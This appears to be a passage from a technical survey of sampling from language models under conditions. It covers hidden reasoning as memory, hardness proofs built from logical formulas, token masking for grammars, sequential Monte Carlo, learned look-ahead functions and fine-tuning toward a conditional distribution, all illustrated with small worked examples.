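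An insertional sampler can even produce the output of some pseudorandom generators, which no fast memoryless sampler can write in any fixed order. The sampler begins with random bits that determine the seed and computes the long string from them. It then inserts more random bits next to the original ones, so that the finished text no longer reveals the seed. But if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, there are sources that an ordinary program with memory can sample easily and no fast memoryless insertional sampler can.

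Memory and insertion make whole texts easier to generate because they let the sampler draw p and q before N. When a user supplies N in the prompt, the sampler can no longer do this, so sampling from the source's conditional distribution after "N," is as hard as it was without them.

### Hidden reasoning as memory

Many current models have a private memory because they write hidden reasoning before they answer. If such a model is asked for the product of two random primes followed by its factors, it can choose the primes in its reasoning, multiply them, and then write the product first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so about 20 tokens of reasoning are enough in principle to store a 100-digit prime. The limits on samplers with little or no memory therefore do not apply to the visible answers of these models.

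Reasoning also gives the model more time to compute. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) describes a formal counterpart, a language model that can emit an empty symbol. Because the symbol doesn't appear in the text, the model can compute for more steps than the text has tokens. The extra steps may help it factor numbers of moderate size. But if no polynomial-time algorithm can factor long numbers, a polynomial amount of reasoning can't either, and a user who supplies a long N still won't get a faithful continuation.

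As before, the probability of a visible answer a after a prompt s is the sum of p(r | s) × p(a | s, r) over all possible reasoning r. The prompt therefore selects a distribution over pairs of reasoning and answer, and the user sees only the answer. While writing the answer, the model computes next-token probabilities given one particular r. It never computes the visible answer's next-token probabilities averaged over every r that could have led to the words so far. Conditioning on one r at a time lets the model get past the limit that Lin and colleagues found, but it makes the e in the first bound hard to measure, because the log loss of a visible answer depends on the whole sum.

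The sum also depends on which reasoning the model draws. In a single exchange, r comes after s, so p(r | s) is the model's probability of generating that reasoning given the prompt. If the chat template leaves out this reasoning in a later turn, the visible conversation includes an answer that depended on text no longer in the model's context. To continue exactly as if that text were still there, the model would have to draw the missing reasoning from its distribution given the visible conversation, as Arnon and colleagues' memoryless sampler does. Ordinary sampling does not guarantee that new reasoning follows that distribution.

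*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies language models as hosts of Hangman. The host chooses a secret word and tells the player where each guessed letter occurs. Suppose the visible letters leave only "cat" and "hat", and the player guesses C. A host who chose "cat" must say yes, and a host who chose "hat" must say no. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it cannot always be right. The paper proves more generally that such a model cannot guarantee answers that fit a word fixed in advance while the conversation leaves more than one word possible.

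It is easy to read too much into the theorem. A memoryless host could say yes to the guess "C" half the time and then stay consistent with that answer, which is now part of the conversation. Over many games, if an honest host picks the two words equally often, both hosts would produce the same conversations in the same proportions. Someone could detect the missing secret only by copying the conversation before the guess and asking about "cat" in one copy and "hat" in the other. An honest host would say yes in exactly one copy, but a memoryless host might say yes in both.

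Baldelli and colleagues use copies this way. They stop a word-guessing game partway and copy it. In one copy they ask the model for its secret word, and in the others they ask about different words that fit the visible letters. They do the same with a simulated patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. Ordinary chat models failed to keep a consistent secret regardless of size, and so did existing memory systems built to retrieve facts from past conversations. Models could do it when they had a private working memory, which a program updates every turn and puts back into the prompt.

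Keeping all the hidden reasoning also works in principle, though Baldelli and colleagues consider it impractical because the prefix grows quickly. Either way, the prefix again contains the secret, so the model can condition on it by ordinary left-to-right sampling.

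## Conditioning on later tokens and on properties of the whole text

A user who wants a line of exactly twelve syllables, or a story that ends happily, wants something that a prefix alone cannot fix. The definition of a conditional distribution covers these cases too. Let c be any condition on a finished text, and let c(x) be 1 if the text x meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p(x | c) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

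where Z is the normalising constant, the sum of p(x) × c(x) over all texts.

If the toy model's second word must be "coat", Z is 0.26. Dividing by Z raises "sun coat" from 0.08 to 0.31 and "rain coat" from 0.18 to 0.69.

"Rain coat" is 2.25 times as probable as "sun coat" both before and after this step. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that conditioning always preserves the ratios between texts that meet the condition. If a model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as probable as the same sentence with "Africa", and both meet the condition, the factor is still 100 afterwards. Kim and colleagues also prove that the conditional distribution has the smallest KL divergence to the original model, −log Z, of all distributions that always meet the condition. For "coat" this is 1.35. A program that chose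 the first word as usual and then always wrote "coat" would also meet the condition, but its divergence would be 1.86 because it would still begin with "sun" four times out of five.

The conditional is therefore a natural target for anyone who wants to impose a requirement and otherwise leave the model's distribution unchanged. But the formula only assigns probabilities to finished texts, and does not provide a way to generate them.

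### Kinds of condition

| Kind of condition | Example | How to test a finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The text begins "Mary had a little" | Compare the first tokens |
| Fixed tokens elsewhere | The text ends "happily ever after" | Compare the tokens at those positions |
| Checkable property | Exactly 50 tokens; two lines that rhyme; a valid chess game | Run a program |
| Judged property | Positive sentiment; no violence | Ask a person or a trained classifier |
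| Graded evidence | A reader would probably find the text polite | Obtain a score between 0 and 1 |

Someone can write down the rules for a checkable property. Most rhymes can be checked with a pronouncing dictionary, and the validity of a chess game can be checked against the laws of chess. Judged properties have no such rules. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) give the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone is hard to trace to any particular word. The judge is often a neural network, which they call a verifier, that takes a whole text and returns 1 or 0.

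A verifier often can't establish with certainty whether a text has a property, so Ahmed and colleagues replace its yes-or-no answer with the probability that the text has it. This makes c(x) a weight between 0 and 1, and the formula stays the same. Suppose a classifier scores toy texts by how likely they are to be packing lists for a winter trip. It gives "sun hat" 0.1, "sun coat" and "rain hat" 0.5 each, and "rain coat" 0.9. Z, the sum of each score times its text's probability, is 0.284, and the probability of "rain" rises from 0.2 to 0.61. Scores like these shift probability without ruling out any text, so "sun hat" still has a quarter of the total.

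In every row of the table, testing a finished text takes fairly little computation, but generating a text that will pass, with the right probability, is harder.

### The exact next-token rule

To sample from p(x | c) left to right, a program needs the probability of each next token given both the text so far and the condition. Bayes' rule provides it:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(c | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

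The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second, p(c | x₁, …, xₜ), is the look-ahead probability, the probability that the text so far will meet the condition once the model has completed it. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the products to sum to one.

In the toy model, the look-ahead probability of "coat" is 0.1 after "sun" and 0.9 after "rain". At the first step, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "sun" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "rain". Dividing both by their sum, 0.26, raises the probability of "rain" from 0.2 to 0.69. At the second step, "coat" has a look-ahead probability of 1 and "hat" has 0, so the program always writes "coat".

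The rule is exact because the intermediate look-ahead probabilities cancel when all the steps are multiplied together. Each one appears in the numerator at one step and in the denominator at the next, so the product is p(x) times c(x), divided by Z, the look-ahead probability of the empty text. A program that could compute look-ahead probabilities could therefore sample from any conditional, one token at a time.

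After a prompt, all the look-ahead probabilities are 1, so the rule leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

Other conditions can affect a text long before the words they mention would appear. Kim and colleagues explain that if a text must not contain the word "malaria", the exact conditional distribution makes some earlier phrases less probable, such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". Similarly, a text that must contain "trophy" somewhere will tend to begin differently from one without that requirement.

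### The cost of looking ahead

By definition, the look-ahead probability is a sum over every possible way of finishing the text:

p(c | x₁, …, xₜ) = sum over all continuations y of p(y | x₁, …, xₜ) × c(x₁, …, xₜ, y)

With 20 tokens still to write and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ continuations, and the rule requires a separate sum for every candidate token. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe adding them all up as exact but clearly infeasible. Even very simple conditions have this problem, such as a text ending in "love", an example from Ahmed and colleagues, or a sentence ending in "dog", from *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024). In a language model, the probability of "love" in the last position depends on everything before it, whereas finding that probability would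 take a single look-up if the model chose every token independently.

Pachet and Roy show that there is probably no fast general way to compute the sum for endings, by building a model in which the sum counts the solutions to a logical problem. The number of terms alone does not prove that the sum is hard to compute, because the normalising constant for a prompt is also an enormous sum, yet it reduces to a short product.

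### A logical formula inside a language model

A logical formula joins variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. For example, an assignment satisfies "v1 or v2" unless it makes both variables false. Checking one assignment is quick even for a long formula. But finding a satisfying assignment is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every formula that has one.

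For a formula with m variables, Pachet and Roy define a model that writes texts as follows:

1. It writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. They represent a random assignment, with 1 for true.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, it writes the end marker.
3. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, b₀ or b₁, with equal probability, and then the end marker.

The next-token probabilities are quick to compute, because the only real work is checking one assignment. The condition is that the text has exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end marker. For "v1 or v2" the model can write five texts:

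| Text before the end marker | Satisfies "v1 or v2"? | Probability | Meets the length condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 b₀ | No | 0.125 | No |
| 0 0 b₁ | No | 0.125 | No |
| 0 1 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 0 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 1 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |

Three of the four assignments satisfy the formula, so Z is 3/4. At the first step, the look-ahead probability is 1 after "1" and 1/2 after "0", so the exact rule raises the probability of "1" from 1/2 to 2/3.

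For any formula, Z is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. A program that computed Z exactly for every such model would therefore count the satisfying assignments of every formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It is also at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, since one exists whenever the count is above zero. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments.

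The condition in this proof is very simple, since a program can check it just by counting tokens. All the difficulty comes from the model, because its last step depends on every token before it.

Other requirements are hard because they include exact length as a special case. If every token counts as one syllable, an exact number of syllables is an exact length. Infilling means filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending. With an empty beginning, the end marker as the ending and a fixed total length, it becomes the condition in the proof. Because the ending is given, each candidate token for the gap needs a look-ahead probability. Pachet and Roy conclude that exact infilling cannot, in general, be done by quickly adjusting the next-token probabilities of an existing model. (Systems trained specially for infilling use a different model.) Requiring "coat" as the second word in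 the toy model is a small instance of infilling, with a gap of one word and nothing before it.

The two filler tokens are used in a different proof, which concerns finding the single most probable text. They split the probability of each failing assignment between two texts, so each failing text has half the probability of a satisfying one (0.125 against 0.25 in the table). If the formula has any solutions, the most probable text contains one, so finding that text is NP-hard even without a condition.

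### From computing the constant to drawing samples

This shows only that Z is hard to compute exactly. A sampler might not need to compute it, just as some of Arnon and colleagues' samplers don't compute next-token probabilities. But in Pachet and Roy's construction, every text that meets the length condition encodes a satisfying assignment, so a fast exact sampler for the conditional distribution would solve any satisfiable formula with a single sample.

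Even a poor approximation to the conditional could be used to find a satisfying assignment. Suppose a sampler's total variation distance from the conditional is 0.99, where the maximum is 1. The conditional always produces a satisfying assignment, so this sampler must produce one at least 1 per cent of the time. If the formula has a solution, someone who draws 500 texts and checks each one has a less than 1 per cent chance of finding no satisfying assignment. No fast sampler can therefore achieve even this accuracy in the worst case, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every satisfiable formula, which most computer scientists doubt. *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* (2020) makes the same argument for normalising flows, which are generative models that transform random noise through a series of reversible steps.

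Sampling and counting are related more generally. For any text x that meets a yes-or-no condition, rearranging the definition gives Z = p(x) / p(x | c). In the example above, "1 1" has probability 1/4 under the model and 1/3 under the conditional, so Z is again 0.75. Anyone with a good sampler for the conditional could estimate the 1/3 from how often each token follows the ones before it, and so approximate Z. According to *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015), Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that for many problems, drawing solutions almost uniformly and counting them approximately are similarly hard.

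Pachet and Roy need a new model for each formula, which leaves open whether someone could train a fast model to match the conditional distribution for one particular model and condition. Kim and colleagues prove that this can be impossible too, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. Their model generates a formula, a separator and a candidate assignment, and the condition is that the assignment satisfies the formula. Under the conditional distribution, a formula has positive probability if some assignment satisfies it and zero probability otherwise. If a model had this distribution and its next-token probabilities could be computed quickly, someone could use it to decide quickly whether any formula can be satisfied, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

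This rules out an exact match, however long the model is trained, but not a close one. A model could still give every invalid text a tiny probability, or fail only on formulas that rarely appear. Arnon and colleagues' results assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because these functions must be hard to reverse on typical inputs, not just on the worst ones.

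### Limits of the hardness results

All these worst-case results show that some combinations of model and condition are hard, in a class that includes models built to check logical formulas rather than to write ordinary text. A particular combination may be easy. "V1 or v2" is easy because three out of four ordinary samples meet the condition. Sampling becomes a serious problem when Z is tiny and nothing about the model indicates which beginnings lead to text that meets the condition.

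Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable or produce an approximate rhyme. These failures are consistent with the theorems, but the theorems can't establish the cause. A model that lacked accurate information about how its tokens are pronounced would make the same mistakes. A line of twelve syllables may also have many acceptable endings.

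Some conditions other than prefixes are also easy to impose on any language model. Suppose the first two tokens have to be the same. The look-ahead probability for each possible first token is then the probability that it repeats. Drawing the first token as usual and copying it would ignore this probability and give the wrong distribution. If "the" begins a text with probability 0.05 but follows itself with probability 0.0001, and "very" begins a text with probability 0.001 but follows itself with probability 0.05, then "very very" should be ten times as common as "the the". With a vocabulary of 100,000, computing the look-ahead probability for every possible first token takes 100,000 evaluations of the network, which is a lot of computation but feasible. After the second token, all the look-ahead probabilities are 1.

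The computation required rises quickly. An arbitrary condition on the first three tokens can take 10¹⁰ evaluations, one for each possible choice of the first two tokens. If a text must begin with the prime factors of a given 200-digit number, its early tokens also determine whether it meets the condition, but finding those tokens is as hard as factoring the number.

### Models with bounded memory

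A model has bounded memory if its next-token probabilities depend on a summary of the text so far that can take only a limited number of values. One example is an n-gram model, which uses only the last few tokens. Another is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and generates each token according to its current state.

Suppose a packing list covers 100 days with one item per day. The weather on each day is sun or rain, and it stays the same the next day with probability 0.7. On sunny days the model writes "hat" with probability 0.9 and "coat" with probability 0.1, and on rainy days these probabilities are swapped. The last item has to be "coat". The probability of meeting this condition is 0.1 if the last day is sunny and 0.9 if it is rainy. Given the weather one day earlier, the probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 for sun and 0.66 for rain. Another day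 earlier, it is 0.436 for sun and 0.564 for rain. Repeating this back to the first day takes only 200 numbers, although there are 2⁹⁹ ways to continue the list after the first item. Two numbers per day are enough because, once the day's weather is known, the earlier weather and items don't affect the probability that the last item is "coat".

Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe this backward calculation for a text that must end in "world". To look ahead from a prefix, the program combines the stored numbers with the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The stored numbers don't depend on the prefix, so the program can compute them once and use them for every text.

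The method extends to any condition that a small deterministic automaton can check. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, reads a text once, token by token, and accepts or rejects it at the end. Each token leads from the current state to at most one next state. If the list must contain exactly three coats, for instance, the automaton counts the coats so far, and the program stores one number for each combination of day, weather and count.

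Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, study constraints given as nondeterministic automata. Such an automaton can have several possible next states for the same token. This makes it much more compact than a deterministic one, and converting it can increase the number of states exponentially. However, it may accept the same text in more than one way. If "Alice" and "Bob" have to occur two positions apart, then "Alice Bob Bob Alice" meets the condition in two ways and would be counted twice. Counting the accepted texts of a given length exactly is #P-complete, but fast randomised algorithms can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Sun and Meel extend this to hidden Markov models by sampling possible continuations for each state and counting a continuation only under the first state that accepts it. A normalising constant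 that is hard to compute exactly can therefore still be easy to estimate, which is not the case for general logical formulas.

These methods need both a simple model and a simple condition. Even a model that only writes random zeros and ones is hard to condition on the digits satisfying a given formula, because the constant is the same as in Pachet and Roy's proof. Ahmed and colleagues similarly distinguish between a lack of structure in the distribution and in the condition, and cite proofs that even a verifier with a single artificial neuron can make conditioning hard.

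A language model with a limited context window also has bounded memory, but a window of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, which is too many for a table with a row for each. Using a small hidden Markov model in place of the language model makes the calculation feasible but approximate.

### Prefixes and later events

How hard a condition is to sample under doesn't depend simply on whether it fixes tokens, as a prompt does, or specifies a property of the text, such as positive sentiment. For example, conditioning on one fixed token at the end of a text can be hard, while conditioning on the property that the first two tokens match is easy.

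Every property can be turned into a token. Suppose a program adds a verdict to each finished text x, "pass" with probability c(x) and otherwise "fail". The model and the program together still generate tokens from left to right, and conditioning on the property is the same as conditioning on the last token being "pass". With the earlier winter classifier, "pass" has a total probability of 0.284, and 61 per cent of the texts that receive it begin with "rain". In Pachet and Roy's model, the end marker serves as this kind of verdict on the formula.

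A condition can serve as an ordinary prompt only if its tokens are available before sampling starts, which depends on the order of writing. A right-to-left version of the toy model would choose the second word first, writing "coat" with probability 0.26 and then "rain" to its left with probability 0.69. For that model, a fixed ending would be an ordinary prompt, and a fixed beginning would require looking ahead. Similarly, if the verdict came at the start of each text, the condition would be a prompt, but someone would have to train the model to predict a whole text from its verdict.

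## Approximate ways to sample text with a required property

There is probably no fast general way to compute look-ahead probabilities, so practical methods replace them with quantities that are easier to compute. Some keep the original model unchanged and do extra computation while sampling. Others train a new model, whose distribution may differ from the original model's conditional distribution.

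### Filtering complete texts

The simplest method is to generate and check complete texts until one meets the condition. That text is an exact sample from the conditional distribution, because discarding failures doesn't change the relative probabilities of the texts that pass. If the condition is a score between 0 and 1, keeping each text with a probability equal to its score also gives an exact sample.

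Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so filtering takes 1/Z attempts on average. Requiring "coat" in the toy model takes about 3.8 attempts (1/0.26), but rarer properties can take hundreds. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small Google model, write texts of 30 tokens, and only 0.23 per cent of them contained "amazing", or about one in 435. In a second test, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to continue a negative opening and end on a highly positive sentence, which it did about once in 200 attempts.

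Best-of-n sampling is similar, but it generates a fixed number of texts. As Ahmed and colleagues describe it, a program generates n complete texts and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't sample from the conditional distribution. With the earlier winter classifier, "rain coat" has a conditional probability of 0.57, but best-of-ten sampling returns it with probability 0.86.

### Masking forbidden tokens

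A program can also check the condition before each token is drawn. In this method, called masking, it removes every token that would make a valid text impossible and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In effect, this replaces the look-ahead probability with 1 if the text can still meet the condition and 0 if it can't. A parser can check this quickly for many grammars, so masking is a common way to make models write in data formats such as JSON. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar among the systems that use it.

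Masking needs only one pass through the text, but it distorts the distribution. If the toy model's second word must be "coat", the mask removes nothing at the first step, because "coat" can follow either word. The model therefore begins with "sun" 80 per cent of the time, and the mask then forces it to write "coat". "Sun coat" ends up with a probability of 0.8, when the true conditional gives it 0.31. In general, a valid text x has the probability

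p(x) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

under masking, where mₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t before rescaling. For "sun coat" this is 0.08 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.8, and for "rain coat" it is 0.18 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.2. The division favours texts in which the mask had to force an improbable token. "Rain coat" should be 2.25 times as probable as "sun coat", but masking makes it a quarter as probable.

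The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that writes five random binary digits and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and strings beginning with 1. Seventeen strings are valid, and each should have probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and then only zeros can follow, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show how masking affects ordinary prose. They asked for continuations of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Masking produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which fit the limit but had no good ending within it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking keeps a beginning even when its most probable continuations break the rule.

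Masking is exact if, at every step, all permitted tokens have the same look-ahead probability. Suppose the toy model must write either "sun hat" or "rain coat". The look-ahead probability is 0.9 after both "sun" and "rain", so conditioning doesn't change their relative probabilities. Masking gives "sun hat" probability 0.8 and "rain coat" 0.2, and so does the true conditional distribution (0.72 / 0.90 and 0.18 / 0.90).

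Masking can also fail to produce a valid text. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening brackets in a JSON object. The mask permits each bracket because a later one could close it, but the text may reach its maximum length first. They propose a stricter mask that permits a token only if a valid text can still fit in the remaining space. This guarantees a valid text, but the mask still doesn't distinguish completions the model is likely to write from those it would almost never write.

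Sun and Meel prove that their method, which combines an automaton with a hidden Markov model, always returns a valid text even if its look-ahead estimates are inaccurate. Validity is therefore no evidence that a program has sampled from the right distribution, but some users only need validity. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that matched the target programming language improved code generation, and Gemma-2-2B benefited more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

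### Correcting the mask

Multiplying each permitted token's probability by its look-ahead probability would remove the distortion. SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, estimates the look-ahead probability with a small separate model. They generate 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and record whether each finished text is valid. They train a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict this outcome at each token. The model's inputs are the token and the current state of the parser and the lexer, which groups characters into words and symbols.

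In the toy model, about 800 of 1,000 texts would begin with "sun", and about 80 of those would end in "coat". The other 200 or so would begin with "rain", and about 180 of those would end in "coat". The regression could learn the correct factors, 0.1 and 0.9, from these counts. It would be less accurate for longer texts, because SHIM gives the same estimate to any two beginnings that leave the parser in the same state, even if the model would continue them differently.

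Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on grammars for computer arithmetic and for database queries. They measured KL divergence from a target distribution, which they estimated from valid samples because calculating it exactly required too much computation. Averaged across grammars, SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

Özgü and colleagues also compared SHIM with ASAp, which repeatedly draws texts and adjusts its probabilities towards the target. This approach, known as grammar-aligned decoding, comes from Park and colleagues. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, it matches the conditional only in the limit of many samples. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, and its divergence was roughly ten times SHIM's and worse than that of masking without any correction.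 The guarantee in the limit evidently doesn't ensure accuracy with a realistic number of samples. The comparison somewhat favours SHIM, since it learns from its 1,000 texts before the test begins.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Masking produces the wrong distribution, but the size of the error is easy to calculate. Multiplying a masked text's probability by m₁ × … × mₙ gives back p(x), which is proportional to the true conditional. A program can therefore generate many texts with a mask, give each one this product as a weight, and choose among them in proportion to their weights. This is called importance sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during writing, so that the program can abandon unpromising texts early. It keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

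1. Propose: extend every partial text by one token, using the model's own probabilities, a mask or some other rule.
2. Weight: give each partial text a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal rule and the target.
3. Copy or drop: draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Partial texts with high weights tend to be copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

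Suppose we run 100 particles through the toy model, with "coat" required as the second word and masking as the proposal rule. After the first step, about 80 particles are "sun" and 20 are "rain". The mask has removed nothing yet, so every weight is 1. At the second step, every particle gets "coat", and its weight becomes the probability that the model gave "coat" before masking, which is 0.1 after "sun" and 0.9 after "rain". The total weight is 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 26, and the "rain coat" particles hold 18 of it. After copying and dropping, about 69 particles are "rain coat" and 31 are "sun coat", as in the true conditional distribution. The average weight, 26 / 100, also estimates Z.

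With few particles, the result is biased towards the proposal. A single particle gives the same result as masking, so "rain coat" appears 20 per cent of the time. With five, there is a 33 per cent chance that none begins with "rain", and reweighting cannot then produce "rain coat". Overall, a text drawn from the final five is "rain coat" 51 per cent of the time. The figure approaches 69 per cent as the number of particles grows.

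The 69 copies of "rain coat" come from about 20 originals. In a longer text, repeated copying can leave every particle with the same beginning. Programs often reduce this problem by skipping the third step while the weights are fairly equal and carrying the weights forward. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) measures how equal the weights are by the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 26² / 17, or about 40 out of 100. The program copies and drops particles only if this number is below a chosen threshold. The same paper also makes the proposal step faster. Checking 100,000 tokens against a complicated rule is slow, so its program draws a token, checks only that one, and draws again if the rule forbids it. The program then uses random weights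 that are correct on average in place of the exact ones.

Lew and colleagues also use sequential Monte Carlo for infilling. The program proposes text for a gap, adds the known words that follow, and weights the result by the probability the model gives those words there. Many particles share a beginning, so storing the network's computations for it avoids repeating them. Lew and colleagues say the total computation is close to that of beam search, which also keeps several partial texts but looks for the most probable one. The two methods can give very different results. A wide beam search completed "The Fed says" with "no", which had a probability of only about 8 in a million under LLaMA-7b but was still more probable than any particular longer text.

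Ahmed and colleagues warn that when the proposal is bad, the number of particles that copying and dropping requires can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Dang and colleagues therefore improve the proposal by training a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and combining it with an automaton for the condition. This gives an approximate look-ahead probability for every candidate token. In tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries, the samples approached the target distribution with significantly fewer particles than when the proposal was a mask. Researchers still use the basic method. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to small language models, with grammar requirements that each text either meets or fails.

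### Learned look-ahead functions

For some conditions, such as requiring a book review to be positive, a mask would permit nearly every token until the end, because almost any beginning can still lead to a positive review. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead train a neural network to score partial texts. They call the scores twists, and prove that the best possible twist is the look-ahead probability, up to a constant factor. Training raises the scores of beginnings taken from texts that fit the target and lowers the scores of beginnings that the current twists favour.

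The program uses the twists both to propose tokens and to weight particles. At the last step, it replaces the twist with the actual condition, so errors in the twists don't change the target. Suppose a badly trained network gives "sun" a twist of 0.3 and "rain" 0.7, when the look-ahead probabilities for "coat" are 0.1 and 0.9. The proposal then begins with "sun" 63 per cent of the time. The final weights are 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 for "sun coat" and 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 for "rain coat", which reduce the share of "sun coat" to 31 per cent. With bad twists, the method needs more particles to get an accurate result.

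Zhao and colleagues also provide a way to check that result. Sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound on log Z and, given an exact sample from the target, an upper bound too. The gap between these bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distribution of the samples and the target. An exact sample is sometimes easy to get. For infilling, one can generate a complete text and condition on its beginning and ending, which makes its middle an exact sample. The paper applies twists to infilling, to reviews with a chosen sentiment, and to the deliberate generation of undesirable text for safety testing. The main practical drawback, which *Sampling for Quality* (2026) points out, is that the twists require additional neural networks.

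Ahmed and colleagues avoid this training with a method called SConE. For each of the most probable next tokens, a second model quickly drafts one possible continuation. The program then treats the later tokens as independent of one another, each with probabilities that depend on the rest of the draft. It also replaces the verifier, the network that scores text for the required property, with a linear approximation based on the verifier's gradient at the draft. These simplifications let the program estimate the verifier's average score over all continuations similar to the draft, which it uses as the look-ahead probability. Ahmed and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the resulting texts had the required toxicity level, sentiment or topic, with no loss of quality. But both simplifications are least accurate for continuations that differ greatly from the draft, and no final weighting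 corrects the error.

LTLA, a system by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, uses a hidden Markov model to look ahead, but changes how that model takes in the text so far. An ordinary hidden Markov model that imitates GPT-2 predicts almost the same words after "they fired the coach after just one" as it does when "employee" replaces "coach". This is partly because it carries everything forward in a single hidden state. With 4,096 states, the continuation can depend on at most 12 bits of information about the beginning. LTLA instead predicts the hidden state from the language model's own internal representation of the text, and the hidden Markov model looks ahead from there. The 12-bit limit still applies, but LTLA uses those bits better. It substantially reduced the error on the next token, though it helped less with tokens further ahead.

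In a test that required GPT-2 to write sentences containing given keywords, LTLA and an ordinary hidden Markov model both met the condition every time. FUDGE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to look ahead, met it 47 per cent of the time. LTLA's sentences were also closer to human-written ones than the hidden Markov model's were (0.321 against 0.290 on a standard measure of word overlap). The test used beam search to find the text most probable under the base model, so it doesn't show that LTLA samples accurately from the conditional distribution.

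In a second test, Yidou-Weng and colleagues used LTLA to make GPT-2's continuations of web text less toxic. The average toxicity score fell from 0.254 to 0.015, and generation took only 14 per cent longer. Looking ahead with an ordinary hidden Markov model had already lowered the score to 0.016, so LTLA improved on it only slightly. The hidden Markov model doesn't need retraining for each new condition, and the base model stays the same. However, the output follows the base model's conditional distribution only as closely as the hidden Markov model imitates the base model.

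### Training a model towards the conditional

Someone who needs many texts with the same property can do the extra computation during training instead of each time they sample. Generating texts, filtering them, and fine-tuning the model on those that pass yields very few examples when only one attempt in 435 succeeds. Kim and colleagues got better results by sampling from the model as it improved, so that a growing share of the samples passed. They started this training with a prompt that asked for "amazing", which gave them more usable examples early on.

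Fine-tuning can't rule out any text completely, so Kim and colleagues still filter the trained model's output. Training raised the share of texts containing the word "amazing" from 0.0023 to 0.416, or one in 2.4 attempts. For the stories with positive endings, the share rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

Filtering a trained model isn't exact, however. Suppose a trained toy model begins with "rain" 60 per cent of the time and follows either word with "coat" 90 per cent of the time. Filtering then takes only 1.1 attempts on average, but 60 per cent of the resulting texts are "rain coat" instead of the correct 69. Kim and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the true conditional to the trained model is the sum of the divergence that remains after filtering and −log of the share of texts that pass. For the original model and "amazing", the first part is zero and the second is about 6.1. Training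 reduced the second part to about 0.9 and introduced what Kim and colleagues describe as minimal distortion in the first. Lowering the total therefore limits both the error and the number of attempts.

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to sample directly from the conditional distribution. "Amortizing" means doing a calculation once, in training, instead of repeating it for every sample. In one example, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry, and the model has to supply the middle, such as "She ate a mouse". The original model can easily compute the probability of the whole story with any given middle. Hu and colleagues use this probability as a reward and train the second model to write each middle with a probability proportional to its reward. The training method,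 called a generative flow network, compares ratios of rewards, so it doesn't need the normalising constant.

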